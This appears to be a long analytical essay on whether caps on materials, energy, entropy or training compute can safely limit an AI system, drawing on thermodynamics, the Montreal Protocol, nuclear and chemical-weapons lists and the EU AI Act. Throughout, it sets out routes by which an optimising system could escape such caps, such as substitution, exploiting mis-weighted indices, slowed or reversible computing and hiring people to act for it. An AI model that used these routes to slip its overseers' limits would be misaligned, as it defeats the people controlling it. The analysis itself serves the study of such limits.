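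### How a cap pushes use towards other inputs

Suppose a system uses x units of copper and y units of aluminium to make √(xy) units of a product, and a unit of either metal costs $1. The cheapest way to make 100 units of product is to use 100 units of each metal, for $200. If the designer caps copper at 25 units but doesn't limit aluminium, the system can still make 100 units of product, but it now needs 400 units of aluminium and spends $425. If a unit of copper does 1 unit of damage and a unit of aluminium does half as much, the cap raises total damage from 150 to 225.

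How bad this gets depends on how easily one input replaces the other. Economists measure that ease by the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 for the function above. In the table, each function gives an output of 100 when the system uses 100 units of each metal, and the cap on copper is 25 units.

| Output | Elasticity of substitution | Aluminium needed for an output of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| min(x, y) | 0 | Impossible, since output cannot exceed 25 |
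| 2xy / (x + y) | 0.5 | Impossible, since output stays below 50 |
| √(xy) | 1 | 400 |
| (x + y) / 2 | Infinite | 175 |

For functions of this family, a cap on one input bounds output only if the elasticity is below 1. At 1 or above, a system that maximises output and gets aluminium for free will use all that is available, because each extra unit increases output. The designer has to know the elasticity for technology that may not exist yet, and a discovery can raise it.

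The cap itself encourages that discovery. At 25 units of copper and 400 of aluminium, one more unit of copper would let the system save about 16 units of aluminium without losing any output. A material that does copper's job without counting as copper would save just as much, so a tighter cap gives the system more reason to look for one. People respond in the same way. Menke, in *Cornucopians and Convervation*, describes the view that scarcity drives innovation and that the substitute may be better than the original, as when optical fibres replaced copper wires. Daly thought that anyone with Simon's faith in technology should favour limits on resource use, since the limits would force inventors to get more out of each unit. A designer who relied on the cap for safety would not want this effect, though a society might.

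### Limits on what a material does

A designer could try to keep substitution from defeating the limit by capping what the material does instead of the material itself. A limit on "conductor capacity", measured as current times distance, might allow 1 million ampere-metres, enough to carry 1,000 amperes over a kilometre. The limit applies equally to copper, aluminium and alloys not yet invented, so the system can't avoid it by switching metals.

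The system can still get more power from the same capacity by raising the voltage. The power a cable carries is its current times its voltage, so 1,000 amperes deliver 10 megawatts at 10,000 volts and 100 megawatts at 100,000 volts. If the designer caps power times distance instead, the system can build its factory next to the power station. If the cables were for messages, the system can use optical fibre, which conducts no current. Each broader definition rules out one of these workarounds but brings the limit closer to a full statement of what the designer wanted, which a resource limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

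A limit on function can also miss the source of the harm. The damage from ozone-depleting refrigerants came from the chemicals, not the cooling, so a cap on cooling would have restricted the wrong thing.

Life-cycle assessment, a standard method for totalling a product's environmental burdens from mine to scrapyard, considers both what the product does and what it is made of. Assessors first fix a functional unit, such as carrying 1,000 amperes over a kilometre for 30 years, and then count the materials each design needs to provide it. To add quantities of different elements, such as copper and gold, they multiply each mass by a weighting factor, commonly the element's abiotic depletion potential. This factor is D/R² for the element divided by D/R² for antimony, where D is the amount the world extracts each year and R is the reserve. The product's total is then in kilograms of "antimony equivalent".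 Dividing by R twice gives a high factor to elements that people are using up quickly and also to those with small reserves.

A cap in antimony equivalents is better than a cap on copper alone because it would stop a system from escaping the limit simply by switching to another scarce metal. But assessors have long disagreed about which estimate of a material's stock to use for R. Replacing the Geological Survey's figure for known copper reserves, 830 million tonnes, with its figure for identified and undiscovered resources, 5.6 billion tonnes, makes copper's weight about 45 times smaller if the figures for antimony stay the same. Known reserves also grow when people look for ore, so a system could loosen its own limit by prospecting. An estimate of all the copper in the Earth's crust would avoid this, but it includes copper that nobody could afford to extract, and Simon called such totals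 a ridiculously optimistic ceiling.

The formula also has no term for substitution, so an element with an excellent substitute can weigh as much as one with none. It doesn't measure other kinds of damage either, such as poisoned rivers, which assessors have to count separately. The weights will therefore be wrong for many purposes, and an optimiser will exploit the errors. In the example with copper and aluminium, suppose the cap is 100 units of weighted use, and aluminium has a weight of 0.1 when it should have 0.5. The system gets the most output from 50 units of copper and 500 of aluminium, and does 300 units of damage where the designer expected 100. With the correct weight, it would have used 100 units of aluminium. An assessor comparing two or three cable designs that engineers have already drawn up will seldom meet such an extreme mix, but a system that searches every possible mix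 will find it.

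## Is energy a safer unit than a material?

A system that runs short of copper can switch to aluminium, but nothing can replace energy. Smelting, pumping, cutting and computing all need usable energy, and Goeller and Weinberg's argument that abundant materials can replace scarce ones assumed that there would be enough of it. A system can't make energy either. In *Where Does Energy go in Cosmic Redshift?*, an answer on a University of Illinois website, Mike W. gives the rule that total energy never changes in ordinary local physics. A system that needs more energy has to take it from somewhere, because it can't create energy the way it could make gold from mercury.

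These are good reasons to prefer a cap in joules to a cap in kilograms. The difficulty lies in deciding which joules count.

### Ten kilograms against ten megajoules

The budget that soreff suggested on LessWrong allowed 10 kilograms of matter and 10 megajoules of energy, as if the two were separate. But 10 kilograms of matter at rest holds about 9 × 10¹⁷ joules, or 90 billion times the energy allowance, according to E = mc², where c is the speed of light (about 3 × 10⁸ metres a second).

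If this rest energy counts, the system can use only about a tenth of a microgram of matter, so every plan exceeds the limit, even one that uses a single 200-gram bracket. If rest energy doesn't count, the system can get energy out of matter without using any of its energy allowance. For example, if the cap covers only electricity from the wall socket, the system can bring in a kilogram of petrol, well within its 10-kilogram limit on matter, and burn it for 45 megajoules. Nuclear fuels would give it far more.

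| Process | Energy from 1 kg of fuel | Fuel needed for 10 MJ |
|---|---|---|
| Burning petrol | 4.5 × 10⁷ J | 220 g |
| Fission of uranium-235 | 8 × 10¹³ J | 0.12 mg |
| Fusion of deuterium and tritium | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ J | 0.03 mg |
| Complete conversion of mass | 9 × 10¹⁶ J | 0.0001 mg |

The two nuclear rows assume that every nucleus reacts, and that each fission releases about 200 MeV and each fusion 17.6 MeV. Even fusion releases less than 0.5 per cent of the fuel's rest energy. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) calculate that a typical star radiates away about 0.07 per cent of its mass in its lifetime, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, a paper about civilisations in the distant future.

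The sensible fix is to count the energy in matter only when something releases it. This works for every row of the table if the rule defines "release" broadly enough. A nineteenth-century engineer who rated fuels by the heat they gave off when burned would have put uranium at about 5 megajoules per kilogram, a ninth of the figure for petrol. That would have been too low by a factor of about 16 million. A rule that lists today's known ways to release energy could be wrong in the same way about a process nobody has found yet.

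### Energy that can still do work

The total amount of energy never changes, so nothing uses energy up. After a press has drawn 10 megajoules to bend brackets, nearly all of that energy is still in the workshop, in slightly warmer air and steel. The press has used up the energy's capacity to do work, and physicists have more than one measure of that capacity.

All of them involve entropy, S. In the simplest case S = k ln W, where W is the number of microscopic arrangements that fit what an observer can measure and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The Helmholtz free energy of a system is F = U − TS, where U is its internal energy and T its temperature in kelvin. At constant temperature, the most work a process can deliver is the fall in F.

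Exergy is the most useful work that a system can deliver while it comes into equilibrium with its surroundings. For surroundings at temperature T₀ and pressure p₀, it is

B = (U − U₀) + p₀(V − V₀) − T₀(S − S₀),

where V is volume and U₀, V₀ and S₀ are the system's values once it has reached equilibrium. (If the system can also exchange substances with its surroundings, the formula needs another term for each substance.) An exergy cap would treat 10 megajoules of electricity and 10 megajoules of lukewarm water very differently, which is an improvement on counting joules.

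But exergy depends on which surroundings someone chooses as the reference. If its volume barely changes, a body with heat capacity C at temperature T has an exergy of C[(T − T₀) − T₀ ln(T/T₀)] in surroundings at temperature T₀. Ten kilograms of water at 80°C therefore has 0.23 megajoules of exergy in a room at 20°C and 0.41 megajoules beside a lake at 0°C. The chemical makeup of the surroundings matters even more. Methane is a fuel on Earth because the air contains oxygen. On Saturn's moon Titan, the air contains methane and almost no oxygen, so a tank of oxygen would be the fuel.

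A designer can fix one reference for all purposes, such as air at 20°C, but then the accounts have to cover everything that differs from it. Suppose the system runs an engine between a pond at 20°C and the freezing lake. The pond has no exergy on the fixed reference, so the work uses up exergy in the lake, which is colder than the reference. If the accounting boundary leaves out the lake, the accounts record no exergy used for that work. The designer also has to specify which reactions the reference allows. The usual chemical tables hold atomic nuclei fixed, so they omit fission and fusion. A reference that allowed every nuclear reaction would give ordinary water an enormous exergy, because its hydrogen could in principle fuse.

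### How much computation a joule buys

For an AI system, a designer may care less about bent steel than about how much thinking the energy pays for. The number of operations per joule has changed enormously. According to *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing*, a computer around 1940 dissipated about a hundredth of a joule for each operation on a bit, and by 2005 the figure was about 10⁻¹⁷ joules. A joule cap written in 1940 would have become 10¹⁵ times looser. (Limits on training compute avoid this problem by counting operations instead.)

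Physics does limit one kind of operation, erasing a bit. Rolf Landauer worked out this limit around 1960, and *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) derives it from two general laws. Take a memory of N bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. It has 2^N possible arrangements, so its entropy is Nk ln 2. Resetting every bit to 0 removes that entropy from the memory. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, they can do this only by absorbing at least NkT ln 2 of heat. Energy is conserved, so somebody must supply that heat as work. The minimum work is therefore kT ln 2 for each bit, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K.

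| Technology | Bit operations or erasures for 10 MJ |
|---|---|
| Computer of about 1940 | 10⁹ |
| Computer of about 2005 | 10²⁴ |
| Landauer's limit at 300 K (a warm room) | 3.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Landauer's limit at 2.7 K (the present temperature of deep space) | 3.9 × 10²⁹ |

*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) reports that an experiment confirmed the limit in 2012. The limit sets a known maximum on how much irreversible computing a joule can power, and a cap on copper has no equivalent. At room temperature, no discovery about irreversible computing could make a joule cap more than about 3,500 times looser than it was for 2005 hardware. But the limit applies only to erasing information, and it varies with temperature, which alone explains the factor of 111 between the last two rows of the table.

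John von Neumann reputedly thought that every elementary operation must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy. Landauer's analysis restricted this minimum to logically irreversible operations, those whose inputs can't be worked out from their outputs. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, defends this version against critics who call it false or trivial, and adds the generally accepted converse that a suitable mechanism can in principle carry out any reversible operation without raising entropy. Sandberg and colleagues describe how to make a whole computation reversible. The computer keeps every intermediate result, writes out the answer, and then runs its steps backwards until its memory returns to its starting state. It has to dissipate energy only to set up the input and write the output. So 10 megajoules sets no limit on the number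 of reversible operations.

Real machines would still use some energy, because correcting errors means erasing bits. Driving a computation forwards at a finite speed also causes a kind of friction, and Bennett and colleagues note that the entropy produced per operation is inversely proportional to the time the operation takes. A system under a joule cap can therefore do more by running slowly. If each operation takes ten times as long and uses a tenth of the energy, 10 megajoules is enough for ten times as many operations. One machine would need a hundred times as long to perform them, but a hundred machines could finish in the original time. The cap would then have led the system to use more hardware instead of more energy, much as a copper cap leads it to use aluminium.

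Reversible computing was not close to practical in 2014. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* reports that quantum circuits, which can approximate it, did not scale to large sizes and wasted energy at the system level. Conventional chips lost 30 to 60 per cent of their energy in wires and repeaters, and reversible logic would not reduce that loss. The review does mention "highly exotic" superconducting circuits that ran at 4 K and dissipated less than Landauer's threshold. A designer can probably ignore reversible computing when setting a cap for next year's data centre, but not if the cap has to survive a system's own discoveries in physics.

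### Paying for erasure in another currency

Even erasure does not have to use energy. In *Information erasure without an energy cost* (2010), the memory is a particle whose spin points up or down. The two directions have the same energy but differ in angular momentum. The memory exchanges spin with a large reservoir of mostly aligned particles, while a series of operations links it to more spins, which widens the gap in angular momentum between its two states. Whatever the memory held before, it almost certainly ends up in the state with lower angular momentum. Erasing the bit this way requires angular momentum but no energy. *Beyond Landauer erasure* (2013) concludes that what erasure requires is best thought of in terms of whatever quantity defines the two logic states.

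The original analysis assumed an infinite spin reservoir. Croucher and Vaccaro (2021), in *Memory erasure with finite-sized spin reservoir*, calculate that a finite one erases less information and study how its performance degrades with repeated use. Sandberg and colleagues add that making an ordered reservoir presumably takes physical work, unless a civilisation finds one in nature. A joule cap would therefore limit erasure by a system that prepares its own spins, but not by one that buys or finds them.

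### A dispute over waiting for the cold

Researchers have disagreed in print about what a joule is worth. Sandberg and colleagues proposed the "aestivation hypothesis" to explain why astronomers see no aliens. It holds that advanced civilisations have gathered their resources and are waiting for the universe to cool (to aestivate is to sleep through a hot season). The background radiation is at about 3 K today. In about 1.4 trillion years it will fall to roughly 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, where the temperature of space levels off.

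By Landauer's limit, a joule used then would allow about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as a joule used now, and 10 megajoules would be enough for about 4 × 10⁵⁹. The mass-energy of the Earth alone would allow more computation than burning the entire observable universe would today. The paper takes account of reversible computing, but the civilisations it describes still have to correct errors, which requires some erasure.

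Bennett and colleagues replied that this gain depends on a hidden assumption. They modeled a memory tape, a store of work, a machine that erases bits, and a heat bath that cools over time. The model reproduces the gain from waiting if the store can deliver a lot of work but can't absorb appreciable entropy. All the entropy from the memory must then go into the bath, and moving it there takes less work when the bath is colder.

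Most matter is unlike that store. If a reservoir has entropy S and could hold up to S_max at the same energy, it can absorb entropy from the memory directly. It can erase (S_max − S)/(k ln 2) bits, regardless of the temperature of deep space. S_max − S is called negentropy, and one bit of it erases one bit of error at any time. *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, a plain-language summary of the reply, describes this as having no "penalty for early withdrawal".

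For example, two tanks might each hold 10 kilograms of water, one at 350 K and the other at 300 K. A perfect engine runs on the temperature difference and powers the eraser, which pumps the memory's entropy into the cooler tank until both tanks are at 325 K. The water's total entropy rises by about 250 joules per kelvin, enough to erase 2.6 × 10²⁵ bits, but its total energy does not change. Under a cap on net energy use, these erasures would count as zero joules, although at Landauer's rate for 300 K they would have required about 75 kilojoules.

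Waiting does help once a reservoir has reached the same temperature throughout and only the difference between it and the sky remains. The maximum number of bits that can be erased is then the exergy of the reservoir divided by kT ln 2, where T is the temperature of the sky. For a very cold sky, this number grows in proportion to 1/T. A civilisation that kept using each small temperature difference as it appeared would get almost nothing after the first round. But even then it would not have to wait, because it could build an insulated box, trap some of the background radiation inside, and immediately use it as a second, colder reservoir. An engine running between the two reservoirs would power more erasures until their temperatures were equal, and the civilisation could repeat this for as long as it had matter for more boxes. Because the entropy would go into the box and not into the open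 sky, none of the later gain would be lost. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilisation has no reason to wait until it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used it up.

Sandberg confirmed that they had summarised his argument fairly. Their correction looks sound within the model, though they warn that a realistic cosmology might change both sides' conclusions. The correction doesn't support a fixed exchange rate between joules and computation. If they are right, the resource that runs out is negentropy, which an energy meter doesn't measure. The dispute is also a warning to anyone designing a cap, who may know less thermodynamics than the people on either side.

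### Energy in an expanding universe

On a cosmic scale, even total energy can become undefined. Energy is conserved when the laws of physics and the background they act on stay the same over time, but an expanding universe changes. Weiss and Baez's *Is Energy Conserved in General Relativity?* separates two versions of the rule that are equivalent in flat spacetime. The local version, which says roughly that no energy appears in any tiny piece of spacetime, carries over to general relativity. The version that adds up the energy in a whole region does not, because curved spacetime offers no general way to add quantities from different places.

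*Energy Is Not Conserved* gives the example of light. As space expands, the number of photons in a given collection stays the same, but each one loses energy, so their total energy falls. Some physicists prefer to add a term for gravitational energy that makes up the difference. Mike W. has heard that the two cancel if the universe is finite, though he says he doesn't understand the physics.

This hardly matters for any factory on Earth. Light that crosses intergalactic space for a year loses about 7 parts in 100 billion of its energy, which is less than the error of an electricity meter. A cap on the energy that passes through a particular boundary still has a clear meaning, because it refers only to local physics. A cap on a system's share of "all the energy in the universe" would be a reference failure, because general relativity doesn't define that total.

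### Capping entropy or waste heat

If the resource a system uses up is negentropy, a designer could cap the entropy it produces. A body that absorbs heat Q at temperature T gains Q/T of entropy, so releasing 10 megajoules of heat at 300 K produces about 33,000 joules per kelvin. That is 3.5 × 10²⁷ bits, the same as the number of erasures in the table. Unlike an energy cap, an entropy cap allows that number at every temperature, so a system can't get more erasures by moving its computers somewhere cold. The exergy that a process destroys equals T₀ times the entropy it produces, so an entropy cap also limits wasted capacity for work.

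A limit on entropy production would restrict how much capacity a system wastes but not how much it uses. An ideal motor can drain a battery to lift a thousand tonnes of rock while producing almost no entropy, so a well-engineered plan could still be as large as its batteries allow. Reversible computing could also largely avoid the limit, but *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) points out that negentropy bounds the number of blank bits available even to a reversible computer. A cap on the negentropy a system may hold would therefore limit its memory but not the number of steps it runs.

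A deeper problem is that a discovery can change how much entropy a process produces. Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, imagines that argon consists of two kinds of atom, A1 and A2, which behave identically in every experiment known today. Mixing two bottles of argon therefore produces no entropy. Somebody later discovers an element, "Whifnium", that A2 can pass through but A1 cannot. Chemists can now prepare bottles of pure A1 and pure A2, and mixing one mole of each produces 2R ln 2 of entropy (about 11.5 joules per kelvin, where R is the gas constant), even though every atom may follow exactly the path it would have followed before the discovery.

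The new figure has practical consequences because a Whifnium piston between the gases can extract work as they mix. A2 drifts through the piston while A1 pushes it. A second new element, which lets A1 through but not A2, yields the same amount of work again, for a total of about 3.5 kilojoules at 300 K. Jaynes concludes that entropy is a property of the description an experimenter has chosen, whereas energy is a property of the physical state. He calls the story only slightly fanciful, because the discovery of isotopes came very close to it.

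Suppose an AI system under the entropy cap of 33,000 joules per kelvin discovers Whifnium. Jaynes notes that the old description stays valid for anyone who doesn't use the new pistons, so no measurement made without them would reveal that the entropy accounting needs to change. If the system uses the pistons but its limit still relies on the old description, the argon seems unchanged while heat from the room turns entirely into work, and each mixing is recorded as an entropy decrease of 11.5 joules per kelvin. About 2,900 such mixings would give the system a second full allowance. It would need a supply of unmixed argon, but an entropy cap that a discovery can loosen in this way is hardly more robust than a cap on joules.

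Jaynes's view still has supporters. McGlynn (2025) restates it for teachers and students and is surprised that physicists have largely forgotten it. *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle* (2026) also treats entropy as a measure of ignorance about the microscopic state.

*Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (Ebtekar and Hutter, 2023) uses a definition of entropy that depends less on the observer. It divides the possible states of a system into cells and defines the entropy of a state as K(x) + log π(x), where K(x) is the length of the shortest computer program that identifies the state's cell x, and π(x) is the size of that cell. The choice of computer hardly matters. Even if translating between two machines took 12 gigabytes of code, the entropies calculated using each would differ by no more than 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin.

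The choice of cells is harder to dismiss. The cells must make the system's behaviour approximately memoryless, and which choices do so is an open problem. If the cells record only "an argon atom is here", this entropy fails to account for Whifnium, as the old one did. The definition would also be awkward to enforce, since no program can compute K(x) for every x.

Waste heat is a cruder measure but much easier to take. A machine that neither stores nor exports energy gives off as heat all the energy it takes in or releases from fuel. A cap on waste heat would therefore count the energy released from petrol, uranium and any fuel not yet discovered, but not the rest energy that stays in the steel. An outside inspector could check it with thermometers and flow meters, without access to the system's picture of physics. This probably makes it the best energy-based cap for a fixed installation such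 as a data centre.

An energy cap also has gaps. The system can store energy as fuel, send it away as light, or have the work done outside the boundary. Sunlight also needs a special rule. A square metre of ground in full sun takes in 10 megajoules in under three hours, so a cap that counts all heat would forbid even a small solar panel. A cap that counts only extra heat would permit panels across a whole desert, since most of that sunlight would have warmed the sand anyway.

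None of these refinements deals with plans that do great harm with little energy. Ten megajoules will recharge a phone about 180 times, and a system with a phone can place orders, hire contractors and persuade strangers. The energy used by those people's lorries and furnaces doesn't count towards the system's limit.

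## How have human rules that name particular materials coped with discoveries?

Governments have limited named materials for decades, and new chemistry, new weapons or better engineering have since created problems for several of those limits. Rules on refrigerants, nuclear materials, chemical weapons and AI training give some idea of how long legislators take to extend a list and who has to agree. These rules are only analogies, because people wrote them for other people, and nobody has given an AI system any of them as a goal.

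### Refrigerants that spared the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits listed chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then the usual gases in fridges and spray cans. The limits have always applied to weighted totals. Countries multiply the mass of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, which is 1 for the gas CFC-11, and add up the results for each group.

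Manufacturers switched to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do almost none. But HFCs are strong greenhouse gases, and the original unit did not measure warming.

| Gas | Ozone-depleting potential (CFC-11 = 1) | Global warming potential (carbon dioxide = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1 | 10,900 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 |
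| HFC-134a | 0 | 1,430 |
| HFC-23 | 0 | 14,800 |

A factory that switched from CFC-12 to HFC-134a could make as much as it liked, because the limit weighted each gas by how much ozone it destroys, and HFC-134a's weight was zero. At first the switch also helped the climate, since a kilogram of HFC-134a causes 87 per cent less warming than a kilogram of CFC-12. That gain disappears once people use about 7.6 times as much gas, and demand for cooling was growing fast. This was a mild proxy failure. The chemical names kept their meaning and the limit went on protecting ozone, but a country could comply with it and still do a new kind of harm.

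The member states were slow to amend the treaty even though the science was public. IGSD (2016), an environmental policy institute that supported the change, counts eight years of negotiations before they agreed on the Kigali Amendment in October 2016. IISD, which publishes records of environmental talks, describes many heated discussions in the final week. The amendment took effect at the start of 2019. Only the member states could amend the treaty, and the amendment binds only those that ratify it, though the others will eventually face a ban on trade in HFCs.

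According to UNEP, the United Nations' environment programme, the Kigali Amendment added a list of HFCs and requires countries to state their production, consumption and trade in carbon dioxide equivalents. One tonne of HFC-134a counts as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The negotiators also had to give warming values to some of the older chemicals, because countries calculate their baselines from HFCs and HCFCs together. The Ozone Secretariat's treaty text, *The Kigali Amendment (2016)*, lets the parties adjust the warming values later. IGSD expected the amendment to prevent emissions equivalent to at least 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050, and up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

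The new unit depends on the period chosen. The Protocol's warming values add up each gas's effect over 100 years, so a kilogram of HFC-23 counts for as much as 10 kilograms of HFC-134a. Over 20 years it would count for only about 3, because HFC-134a causes most of its warming early.

Substitution has continued with hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), newer refrigerants that are not on the list of HFCs. They trap very little heat because they break down within days or weeks. Some of them break down into trifluoroacetic acid, which persists in water, and neither the ozone unit nor the warming unit measures this.

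### A nuclear list that its keepers have hardly needed to extend

The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), agreed in 1956, allowed for additions to its list of materials from the start. Arms Control Wonk (2006), a blog on nuclear policy, quotes its definition of "special fissionable material", the material that can fuel a reactor or a bomb. The definition covers plutonium-239, uranium-233, uranium enriched in the isotopes 235 or 233, anything that contains one of these, and any other fissionable material that the agency's Board of Governors decides to include. An isotope is defined by its numbers of protons and neutrons, so these names are about as safe from reference failure as "gold" is.

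The Statute also covers materials that people can turn into the listed ones. Its separate category of "source material" includes natural uranium and thorium. Neither will make a bomb in its natural form, but a reactor can turn uranium-238 into plutonium-239 and thorium into uranium-233. At the 1956 conference, France and India tried and failed to exempt source materials from the agency's controls. Their exemption would have left the same kind of gap as a cap on gold that ignores mercury, which can be turned into gold.

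In 1999 the Board considered using its power to extend the list to cover neptunium and americium. Both build up in reactor fuel, and both can in principle sustain the fast chain reaction that a bomb needs. The Board added neither, because it judged the risk from neptunium to be much lower than the risk from uranium or plutonium, and saw practically no risk from americium at the time. The agency instead arranged for states to report voluntarily on separated stocks and exports. The Board could therefore respond to a borderline case without a new treaty, but it chose weaker controls than listing would have brought.

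American law has a similar clause. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 names plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium as "special nuclear material" and lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission add others. According to the U.S. Code's *Determination of other material as special nuclear material; Presidential assent; effective date*, the commission must first find that the material can release substantial quantities of atomic energy and that listing it serves the common defence and security. The President must then agree in writing. The commission has never added a material, according to the NRC's *Special Nuclear Material*.

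The most natural explanation is that the list was nearly complete. Only a few isotopes can sustain a chain reaction, last long enough to store and be obtained in useful quantities, and physicists had identified the important ones by the 1950s. A high bar for additions could also explain the record, so the record alone doesn't prove that the list is adequate. A resource limit is more likely to last when well-tested physics leaves few possible substitutes. Limits on named refrigerants lacked this protection because many other substances could serve as refrigerants.

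### A ban on a purpose instead of a substance

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemicals mainly according to their intended use. Any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or research, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The convention doesn't list chlorine, which water companies buy by the tonne, but a shell filled with chlorine is a chemical weapon.

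The convention also has lists, called schedules, that determine which chemicals members must declare and open to inspection, with especially strict rules for Schedule 1. Inspectors therefore have less information about a chemical that is missing from the schedules, but using it as a weapon is still banned.

A poisoning in the English city of Salisbury tested this arrangement in 2018, when somebody tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok nerve agent. The Soviet Union had developed these agents during the Cold War, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, but they were not on Schedule 1. The association notes that the convention banned their use as weapons anyway.

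Adding the Novichok agents to the schedule took longer than the science required. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed the change. *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), a decision by the members of the OPCW, which administers the convention, dates the proposal to 16 October 2018. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council approved it in January 2019, although Russia reportedly dissociated itself from the decision. Any member then had 90 days to force a vote of all members by objecting. Russia objected at first but relented after proposing additions of its own, according to Fox News' *Nerve agent Novichok*.

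The members adopted two sets of changes by consensus on 27 November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 600 days after the first proposal, according to Costanzi Research, which studies chemical weapons policy. They were the first additions since 1997, according to Chemistry World, and covered five families of compounds. An entry for a family specifies a chemical skeleton but leaves some of the attached groups open, so it can cover variants that no chemist has made yet.

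### How training compute became a resource limit

More efficient chips don't weaken a limit that counts arithmetic operations instead of joules, but a discovery can still change how much ability each operation yields. The European Union's AI Act uses such a count. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as adding two numbers. The provider of a model above that threshold has extra duties to assess and reduce risk. The rule triggers oversight rather than capping computation, but like a cap, it uses an input as a proxy for danger.

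The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros, and described the threshold as a way to single out the most advanced models. Better training methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations. If the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of g every year, a model that needs C₀ operations today will need C₀/gᵗ after t years. The table uses C₀ = 10²⁵.

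| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 8 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 27 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² | 216 |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²² | 1,000 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 216,000 |

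Doubling the yearly gain from threefold to sixfold makes the three-year reduction eight times as large. For example, a server with eight H100s, a type of chip common in AI data centres, would need about 99 years to perform 10²⁵ operations if each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. After three years of threefold yearly gains, the same server could train an equally able model in about 3.7 years, or in about five and a half months if the gains were sixfold.

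It is uncertain which row of the table is correct. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate that efficiency doubles every eight months, or grows 2.83 times a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rounds this to 3, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. A dollar spent on hardware also buys 1.3 times as much each year, which helps a small developer but doesn't change the number of operations needed.

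More recent estimates are often higher and vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models of similar ability and found yearly reductions in training compute from 2 times to 400 times, with a median of about 10. The paper describes this method as quite unreliable because there was little data. It also warns that, if the method is used carelessly, a fivefold difference in a single month could register as an improvement of 5¹² times a year, or about 244 million.

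There may not be a single correct rate, either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefit depends on how much compute a developer uses. These were the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. If that is right, part of the measured progress came from the growth of training runs, and small developers gained less from the new methods than large ones did. Those results rely on extrapolation, but they are a reason not to assume that a rate measured on the largest models also holds for a single server.

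This makes an automatic schedule hard to write. Suppose a regulator lowers the threshold by a factor of 3 every year so that it keeps matching the same level of ability. If the correct factor is 6, the threshold will be 8 times too high after three years and will miss dangerous models. If the correct factor is 2, it will be about 3.4 times too low and will burden developers of harmless models.

### Should the threshold go up or down?

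Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, which does not go through the full legislative procedure.

Bertuzzi, a journalist at the news service MLex, reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that the Commission would brief member states that September on its plans for updating the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on local firms. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on an internal note seen by MLex, lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory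 threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had still not committed to an update by April, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The consolidated law of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

Whether a training threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. Campaigners want a higher threshold, while *The Closing Window* argues that regulators must lower it as dangerous models become cheaper to train. A threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models has to rise with the largest training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites growth of 4.1 times a year in the compute used for notable models, so a threshold of 10²⁵ that kept pace would rise about 69-fold in three years, to 6.9 × 10²⁶. A threshold meant to catch every model above a fixed level of ability would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²³ over the same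 period, even if the compute needed to reach that level fell only threefold a year.

Both targets started at 10²⁵, but after three years they differ by a factor of nearly 1,900. The phrase "reflect the state of the art" supports the rising version. But training a larger model doesn't make an existing one less able to help with a cyberattack, so a regulator worried about a specific danger has reason to prefer the falling version. A more accurate estimate of efficiency can't settle which target the threshold is meant to track.

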